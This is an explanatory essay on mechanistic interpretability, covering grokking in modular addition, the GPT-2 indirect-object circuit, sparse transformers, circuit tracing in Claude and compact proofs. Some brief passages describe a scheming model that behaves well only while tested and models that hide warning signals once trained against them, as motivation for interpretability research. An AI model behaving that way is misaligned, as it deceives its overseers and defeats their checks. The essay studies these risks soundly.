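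Finally, the researchers replaced parts of the network with their formulas, or removed what the formulas treat as essential, and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
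| Keep only the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*) in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing. Using only the formula for the logits reduces the error to a fifth of its original value. The formula has five fitted numbers and explains 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs).

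The improvement in loss shows that what the formula leaves out doesn't help with addition. It also shows a small mismatch between the formula and the network, because the formula is better at addition. The variance figures are more informative about faithfulness, and by that measure the formula leaves about 5 per cent of the logits' variation unexplained.

Some of these ablations are also odd because the edited logits for one pair depend on the logits for every other pair, whereas each run of the network uses only one pair. To delete a wave from the logits, the researchers ran the network on all the pairs, treated the results as one large pattern, and removed the wave from that pattern. Nanda conceded to AXRP that it was reasonable to object to this.

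The researchers found the same method in other networks they trained. Four networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, with a different set each time. Networks with two layers, other prime moduli or other amounts of training data also used the method, as long as they were trained with weight decay and learned to generalise. The match was sometimes less close. In one network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, which used only two frequencies, the sum of cosines explained 64 per cent of the variance in the logits. Later researchers found that changing the attention mechanism can produce a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages two points on the circle.

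### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it at earlier points in training, when the network still failed on new pairs. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's performance seems stuck.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves that the algorithm uses. It measures how well the network would do if it relied on the algorithm alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread across all frequencies, so deleting a few should barely raise the loss of a network that has memorised the pairs, but should sharply raise the loss of one that depends on the algorithm.

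In the main network these measures divided training into three phases:

1. **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, and restricted loss stays high. The network is learning the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss barely move. But excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies more and more on the algorithm even for pairs it had memorised, and restricted loss begins to fall. The sum of the squared weights falls too.
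3. **Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappear, and test loss suddenly drops.

So most of the algorithm was in place thousands of epochs before the jump, but on new pairs, noise from the memorised solution hid the algorithm's answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, likewise places the jump where the general method becomes competitive with the memorised one.

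Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The algorithm can reach the same training loss as memorisation with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The experiments support this explanation fairly well. With no weight decay or other regularisation, the networks never generalised, and with less weight decay they generalised later. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also make them generalise when used in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

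The amount of training data also mattered. A memorised list of answers grows more complex with each additional pair, while a rule does not. Networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30 to 50 per cent generalised late, and those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised straight away. Grokking happens only when there is just enough data to make the rule slightly simpler than the list.

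The measures don't explain why test loss falls so fast if the algorithm grows gradually and the memorised solution fades gradually. Nanda told AXRP that the paper had not answered this rigorously. One guess was a feedback loop in which, once memorisation reduces the loss by less than the penalty on its weights, removing some of it makes the rest even less useful. Restricted loss also keeps falling during cleanup, so the phases overlap. The researchers could not have used the measures to predict the jump, because defining them required knowing the finished algorithm, and there was no threshold for when the jump would happen.

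*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides training differently, based on networks without attention that added modulo 23. These networks also memorised first, and a network that had memorised *a* + *b* got *b* + *a* right as well. Two stages of generalisation followed. In the first, test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing, because the pressure to reduce the loss and weight decay were both at work. In the second, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy close to perfect. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights were already shrinking well before the drop in test loss. Weight decay seems essential in both cases, but the order of events evidently depends on the network and the training set-up.

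### What "fully reverse engineered" meant

Nanda and Tom Lieberum had published an earlier version of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), in which they acknowledged several unresolved details, mostly in footnotes. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons do not use. One group of neurons is active on every input and has no particular frequency, for no obvious reason. In a longer run, the network changed slightly around epoch 43,000, when it started to attend to the equals sign. They did not know why this happened or how the network had stored its memorised answers.

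The biggest gap was in step 2 of the algorithm. Attention supplies some of the products, but the MLP supplies others, and a ReLU neuron has no direct way to multiply two inputs. Nanda and Lieberum showed that it can nevertheless produce something like a product:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(*wa*) + 0.695 cos(*wb*) + 0.43 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*)

The identities use terms like the last one. But each neuron also outputs the other terms, in its own mixture, and the approximation does not explain how hundreds of neurons combine so that the unwanted terms cancel and only the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*) reach the logits. Nanda and Lieberum observed that this happens and called the details "highly convoluted".

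In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticized the 2023 study for giving formulas for the MLP's inputs and outputs but none for how the layer turns one into the other. Confirming that the layer does its job therefore meant running it on every pair, which is equally possible for a layer nobody understands. Yip and colleagues later described the MLP's work as a form of numerical integration, though in networks that use the Pizza algorithm.

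In their 2023 abstract, the researchers claimed to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks", and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, still describes the addition algorithm in the same terms. That wording is defensible because an explicit formula describes what the network represents at every stage of the computation. The formulas for the embedding and the output come from the weights themselves, and the checks cover all 12,769 possible inputs. Someone who knows the formulas can predict which wrong answers will come closest and what deleting a frequency will do.

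The conference version's abstract goes further, saying the result shows that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks". The study fell short of that because it did not account for every weight, reproduce the logits exactly or prove that the formulas hold within a stated error. It also set aside the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP, because removing that path left every answer correct, although the loss tripled or quadrupled from its very low starting point. The study also did not supply the unbroken causal chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, because a link was missing at the MLP, where much of the multiplication takes place.

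## The case for full reverse-engineering, and how much of a language model it has explained

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of modular addition on every possible input, because there were only 12,769. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are twenty tokens long. Some researchers still want the same kind of explanation for language models, covering the whole algorithm and not only the parts that are useful today. They call this goal ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and much of the argument for it comes from a comparison with ordinary software.

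### Networks as compiled programs

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and neurons or feature directions to variables.

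A programmer can take such a program apart without trying every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does with any input. A network's weights are the same kind of description. Olah acknowledged that the largest models had hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often come to understand them. He warned readers not to expect short answers, because the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a big, complicated program.

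The comparison also suggests starting with the activations, because a weight means little until one knows what the activations at both ends of it represent. The instruction y = x + 5 similarly means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Someone reverse-engineering software has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one is for, with no names to help. Olah concluded that finding features a person can understand separately is arguably the central task of the field, which helps explain the later effort on sparse autoencoders.

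The comparison is also weakest here. Software tends to have a convenient memory layout, partly because programmers find it easier to think about and partly because hardware handles it efficiently. Training involves no programmer who needs to read the result, but Olah argued that the hardware reason carries over, since functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately and so encourage features to line up with neurons. He admitted, though, that many neurons are polysemantic, and called this a really tricky problem. The comparison is a good reason not to be put off by a network's size alone, but it doesn't show that the network has readable variables to find.

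### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues had already argued in *Zoom In* that it does. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality). They modelled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

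Their evidence for features and circuits went beyond the curve detectors. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond when one side of an image patch is full of fine detail and the other is smooth, which seem to help it find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first, so it is less likely that they merely found what they were looking for. Another circuit recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, the pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both orientations. Olah and colleagues could see this structure in the weights. They argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes.

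They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple features turned up in several vision models. They thought the programme could continue without universality, but in a different form. If universality holds, researchers can build something like a periodic table of features and use it on each new network. If it mostly fails, they have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

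### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, measuring progress on proxy tasks. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of ambitious reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than his team.

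Gao's first argument is that examining a model's internals can distinguish between hypotheses that testing its behaviour can't. A scheming model, which behaves well only to get past its overseers, gives the same answers on their tests as a model that is really well behaved. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by adding print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and the resulting picture can be misleading. Opening a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

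He also argues that understanding remains useful when models change. Future AI systems will probably look very different from today's, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who know why it works have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they support somewhat different research. To separate two hypotheses about scheming, a researcher needs to understand only the part of the model that differs between them, which may be far less than the whole. The argument from change supports a broader study of what recurs from one model to the next, because a complete account of one model's weights goes out of date when its developer replaces the model. Gao also relies on recurring patterns, since he hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach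 researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Gao proposes two families of measurements to answer a common criticism of the ambitious goal, that nobody can tell whether the work is making progress. The first tests features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation alone to predict its activations, replace the real values in the model with those predictions, and measure how much performance drops. The second tests circuits with causal scrubbing or a stricter successor. Gao concedes that neither is foolproof and that full understanding has no agreed definition. But he argues that artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, and imperfect benchmarks haven't prevented rapid progress towards it.

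Gao says the strongest metrics that he and others can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers use weaker ones. He sees an advantage in a metric that nobody has come close to satisfying, since it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But a metric that gives every method zero can't rank today's methods, so the case for progress depends on results from the weaker metrics. Gao also says that stricter tests create a bad incentive, because a team that adopts one may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

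### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Gao's baseline is a circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

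To find the components responsible, they started at the output and worked backwards. Their tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces what one component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and therefore no right answer. The main route through the circuit has three steps:

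1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up this record and alter the queries of later heads so that they pay less attention to John.
3. *Name mover heads* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Unexpectedly, some heads, called *negative name movers*, lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. *Backup name movers* take over when the usual name movers fail. Knocking out all the usual name movers at once reduced the difference between the logits by only 5 per cent.

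The account covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place without trying to explain them. Removing a single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of these later MLPs left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore contribute something essential that the circuit omits. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

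They tested the circuit against three criteria. *Faithfulness* compares the circuit's performance with the whole model's. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the right name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept 87 per cent of the lead, the figure people usually quote. They took the averages separately for each template, so the averaged outputs still gave the circuit the grammar of the sentence.

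A less complete explanation can score better on faithfulness. A cruder circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads, scored better than the fuller one because its lead differed from the model's by only 0.1.

The criterion of *completeness* is meant to catch such cases. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only one has missed half of the mechanism. To detect this, one removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model and compares what is left:

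incompleteness = | performance of circuit without K − performance of model without K |

This should be small for every choice of K. In the example, removing the one known circuit leaves an explanation that can't do the task and a model that still can, so the score is large. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small scores for the 26-head circuit, but a search for the worst case found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of this test, and the crude circuit did about as badly. The 26-head circuit did better on the last criterion, *minimality*, because each of its heads accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original lead in some setting.

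The account did make a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

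The circuit also covers only the choice between two names. It wasn't built to explain why the model offers a name in the first place. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, so about half of the probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, puts the model's accuracy at 79.7 per cent, presumably because it counts any continuation other than the right name as a mistake.

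### Training models that are easier to read

One response to such a tangle is to train models that have less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

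They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuits' parts are much smaller than those in the GPT-2 study. A node is a single neuron or channel (one number in the residual stream or in an attention head), and an edge is a single weight. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

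The ablation test was also stricter. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole training distribution, rather than over sentences that resemble the task, so the averages contained much less information about the task. The circuits still worked, and removing only the circuit ruined performance, as in the earlier quotation-mark example. But they say this test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

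The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a person could look at every connection that the circuit doesn't use. Other circuits have more outside connections. The description of the circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two is just as small, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers examined circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

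The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations are right. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two of them in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. But lengthening the nested list to 40 tokens lowers its average to 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment cause the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which is only a hint that dense models use a similar method.

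Gao cites these results as evidence of progress since 2022. The GPT-2 circuit used 26 heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels, while the new circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, whereas his team built new ones to be easy to explain.

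Sparse models are also very inefficient, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and is more capable, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team doubts that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

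To connect this work to ordinary models, they propose training a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type (single or double) and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. The results show that the sparse model can help find a direction that matters in the dense one, but they are far from showing that both models compute the answer in the same way.

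*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can each be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. That fraction includes the zeros, which need no explanation and make up nearly all the weights in the sparsest models. More informatively, a substantial share of the non-zero weights could also be explained, a far larger share than in the dense models.

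### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition aims for similar simplicity without training a new model. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations as sparse autoencoders do, into a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any one input. In the toy adder from earlier, the weights into the first neuron were 2 and 1, and those into the second were 0 and 1. These weights are the sum of a piece that contains only the 2 and a piece that contains both 1s. For the inputs 3 and 0, only the piece with the 2 affects the answer, and for 0 and 4 only the other does, so each piece handles one of the two numbers.

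Gao and colleagues mention two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which Gao's post calls promising. They are appealing because the pieces are parts of the network itself, so an explanation in terms of them describes the original computation rather than a substitute for it. But according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, the field has still not found a readable way to divide a dense model's weights.

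### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) accepted a less exact explanation so that they could study a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used a method called circuit tracing. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features affect one another and the answer, removed the unimportant parts, and grouped related features by hand.

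For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a more direct path. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". In a rhyming poem, features for the word "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line that ends with it, which suggests that Claude had planned the rhyme. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

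The features don't reproduce the MLPs exactly, and sparse autoencoders leave the same kind of reconstruction error. If a layer's real output is (3, 4) and the features give (3, 3), the squared error is 1, which is 4 per cent of the output's squared length of 25. Even a small error can matter, because a later layer may depend on the missing part. Lindsey and colleagues add the missing part back as "error nodes", which keep the graph accurate but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. This is a serious omission, because the explanation of the GPT-2 circuit was almost entirely about where heads attend and why.

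They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single record of how much of a language model people now understand. The 87 per cent for GPT-2 small is a share of one difference between two logits, on one kind of sentence. Anthropic's quarter is a share of prompts, and a prompt counts even if most of the computation behind it remains unexplained. Neither measures how much of the model's overall ability an explanation could reproduce. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a sceptic of reverse-engineering argued that the field was far from its ambitious goal,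 partly because work at the time "fails to explain much of the performance of models". Later work has explained parts of a much more capable model and, in the sparse transformers, has reached a much finer level of detail, but no one has yet explained a model that capable in that much detail.

### Whether a person could ever hold the whole explanation

In the sharpest reply to Gao's post, a commenter asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thought no person could answer every question about a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Someone who took one question at a time, looking up whatever was relevant, could be certain of an answer only after ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it wrong. The commenter also had a practical objection to settling for answers that are probably right. Partial accounts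 are unreliable, because models compensate when a part fails and contain attention heads that work against the right answer. And if partial accounts are the aim, it's not clear what distinguishes ambitious interpretability from the pragmatic kind.

The point about a single person's memory seems the least troubling. Nobody holds an entire operating system in their head, but engineers can answer hard questions about one because they can look up each part and trust its boundaries. Hidden structure is the main difficulty. A researcher can deal with it in the quotation-mark circuit by going through the 41 edges, but GPT-2 small has no such short list. Someone who had found only its name mover heads would have predicted that removing them would ruin the model's answers, and would have been almost completely wrong. Wang and colleagues did find the backup heads and add them to the circuit, so self-repair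 doesn't invalidate every explanation. But their circuit still failed the worst-case test, and they didn't know why.

Another commenter gave the best reply. Pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal inside a model and then select or train models against it, which encourages models in which the signal disappears but the problem remains. Someone who understands the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and that understanding may be harder to evade. The commenter thought that a line of research should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work and a great deal of AI labour, even if its present results are very limited. This answers the charge that the work is pointless but leaves open whether the goal is possible, and Gao himself says that it might not be.

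Much therefore depends on how much of the work AI can do. Gao and colleagues expect to need its help because their method would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a procedure that groups and labels the features in Anthropic-style graphs with little human help. Its simplified versions of two graphs about capital cities scored 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. Both scores measure how far a graph relies on features rather than error nodes, which have no interpretation. The replacement score is more demanding because it follows whole paths from the prompt to the answer. By that score, nearly half of the influence still passed through error nodes, on a task that Anthropic had used as its introductory example.

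AI agents that design their own experiments could go further, but they are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the team were at Redwood Research. GPT-5 evidently knew the circuit from published accounts. An agent that reports the same heads after running experiments may therefore have remembered them rather than discovered them, so a fair test needs an unpublished circuit.

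## The case for explanations that can be measured as proofs

An AI agent can recite a circuit from memory, and a person can give a convincing but false explanation of a network. Some researchers therefore grade an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that the network performs well. Someone who knows why a network gets its answers right should be able to prove that it does without running it on every input. A better explanation should make that proof shorter or its conclusion stronger.

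The toy adder from earlier is a simple case. Testing it on every pair of digits from 0 to 9 takes 100 runs. But its inputs and weights are never negative, so neither ReLU changes anything, and the output must be ½(2x + y) + ½y = x + y. This proof takes one line and also covers pairs that nobody has tested.

Training rarely produces such round numbers. Suppose the weights into the first neuron are 2.02 and 1.01, those into the second are 0.01 and 0.98, and we round the output to the nearest whole number. The output before rounding is 1.015x + 0.995y, which differs from the true sum by 0.015x − 0.005y. For digits up to 9, this error is at most 0.135. It would have to reach 0.5 to change the rounded answer, so the network is right on all 100 pairs, and the proof is still a few lines long.

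### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. For a particular trained network, they look for a number *b* such that

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

A proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns *b* = 0 needs no computation, but its bound is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Between these extremes, an explanation of the network helps by letting the program skip cases. The program has to assume that any part of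 the network left unexplained lowers accuracy as much as it could.

They tried this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For example, in the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. If the other three numbers are 38s, it gets about 80 per cent.

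Gross and colleagues used this structure to shorten the check. They proved that the network must get a sequence right if it gets right the simpler sequences that keep the largest and the last number and contain at most one other value. For 12, 7, 40, 25, these are the sequences made from 40, 25 and 12 and those made from 40, 25 and 7. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Still shorter proofs use the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention. The program treats all of these numbers as if they did as much harm as the worst of them, so it doesn't have to check them one by one.

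| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three values at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly in the proofs after that. The researchers also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting its free parameters. There are about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 for the third.

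The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits. Some of the proofs treat the whole table of attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern. In the group of proofs where this was clearest, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. The guarantee could therefore be used to measure faithfulness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it works for causal explanations found by any other method.

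### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle already appears in the imperfect adder, whose four weights are off by 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. If nobody knows how these errors combine, a proof has to treat the weights separately and allow for all the errors pushing the same way, which gives a total error of up to 0.015x + 0.015y. For digits up to 9, this is at most 0.27, and the proof still works. For numbers up to 99, the proof covers only pairs that sum to 33 or less, about 6 per cent of the 10,000. The network is right on about 50 per cent, because its errors partly cancel. In the adder, we can close this gap by combining the weights before estimating the error. In a real network, that means multiplying out large matrices, which is the work a short proof is meant to avoid.

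Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in a single layer, where the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished product introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability won't make worst-case proofs useful for deep networks.

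### The missing step in modular addition

An MLP is harder to analyze than an attention head because its neurons are non-linear. Yip and colleagues studied the MLP's role in modular addition, which earlier work had left as a black box. Their networks added two numbers modulo 59 with fixed, equal attention to both, which leads to the Pizza algorithm. Averaging the numbers' two points on the circle produces a wave at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP has to double that angle.

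Each neuron applies a ReLU to this wave, shifted by an angle φ that differs from neuron to neuron. The weights from the neuron to the candidate answers *c* form another wave, shifted by almost exactly 2φ. With many neurons whose shifts are spread around the circle, the sum of their outputs is close to an integral over the whole circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

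The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in the school method of estimating an area, so the MLP carries out a numerical integration. (In the full network, the result is also multiplied by a factor that depends on *a* − *b*.)

This picture also lets us bound the error. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can't move far from a rectangle's height across the rectangle's width. Adding up the worst case for every rectangle gives one bound that holds for all *a*, *b* and *c* at once. The work grows with the number of neurons and doesn't require running through the input pairs. The linear part of the computation is easy to summarise. For the non-linear part, the bound on the error in the main network was between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. Anything under 100 per cent counts as non-vacuous,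 but a bound this loose would not guarantee correct answers. The actual error was only 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a space next to it, which they had no efficient way to take into account.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the account requires. Those networks used 358 frequencies between them. For 82 per cent of these, the actual errors were below 10 per cent, and the median bound was 40 per cent.

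The closer look also showed that the Clock formula explains 98 per cent of the variance in the logits of these supposed Pizza networks, while the Pizza formula explains 86 per cent. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps on exactly those pairs where the Pizza method gives a weak answer. This finding was new, whereas Gross and colleagues had conceded that their own proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition.

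### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is willing to give up the guarantee. Its researchers work on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation and may turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians often reason this way. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A simple argument that treats primes as if they fell at random convinces most mathematicians that there are infinitely many such pairs. A heuristic argument about the imperfect adder could likewise assume that unrelated errors partly cancel until someone finds a reason they don't.

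ARC also wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, since such behavior may be too rare to show up in any test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs. If the conditions tended to occur together, this estimate would be far too low. ARC believes that such a tendency would have a reason, which a fuller explanation would include, and calls this belief the no-coincidence principle.

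ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the term for an estimate that never assumes untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a structural argument predicts an average output of 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be corrected only for those hundred inputs, so it would stay close to 0 until there was a reason to expect the others to behave the same way. This caution makes sense if a model may behave well only when someone is testing it.

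Running a network on *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output / *N*

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's weights. ARC requires the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

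### Tests on rare outputs and random networks

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that methods using a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did. Naive sampling is a weak baseline when an output is so rare that sampling almost never finds it. The team then moved to simpler networks, where it could develop the theory.

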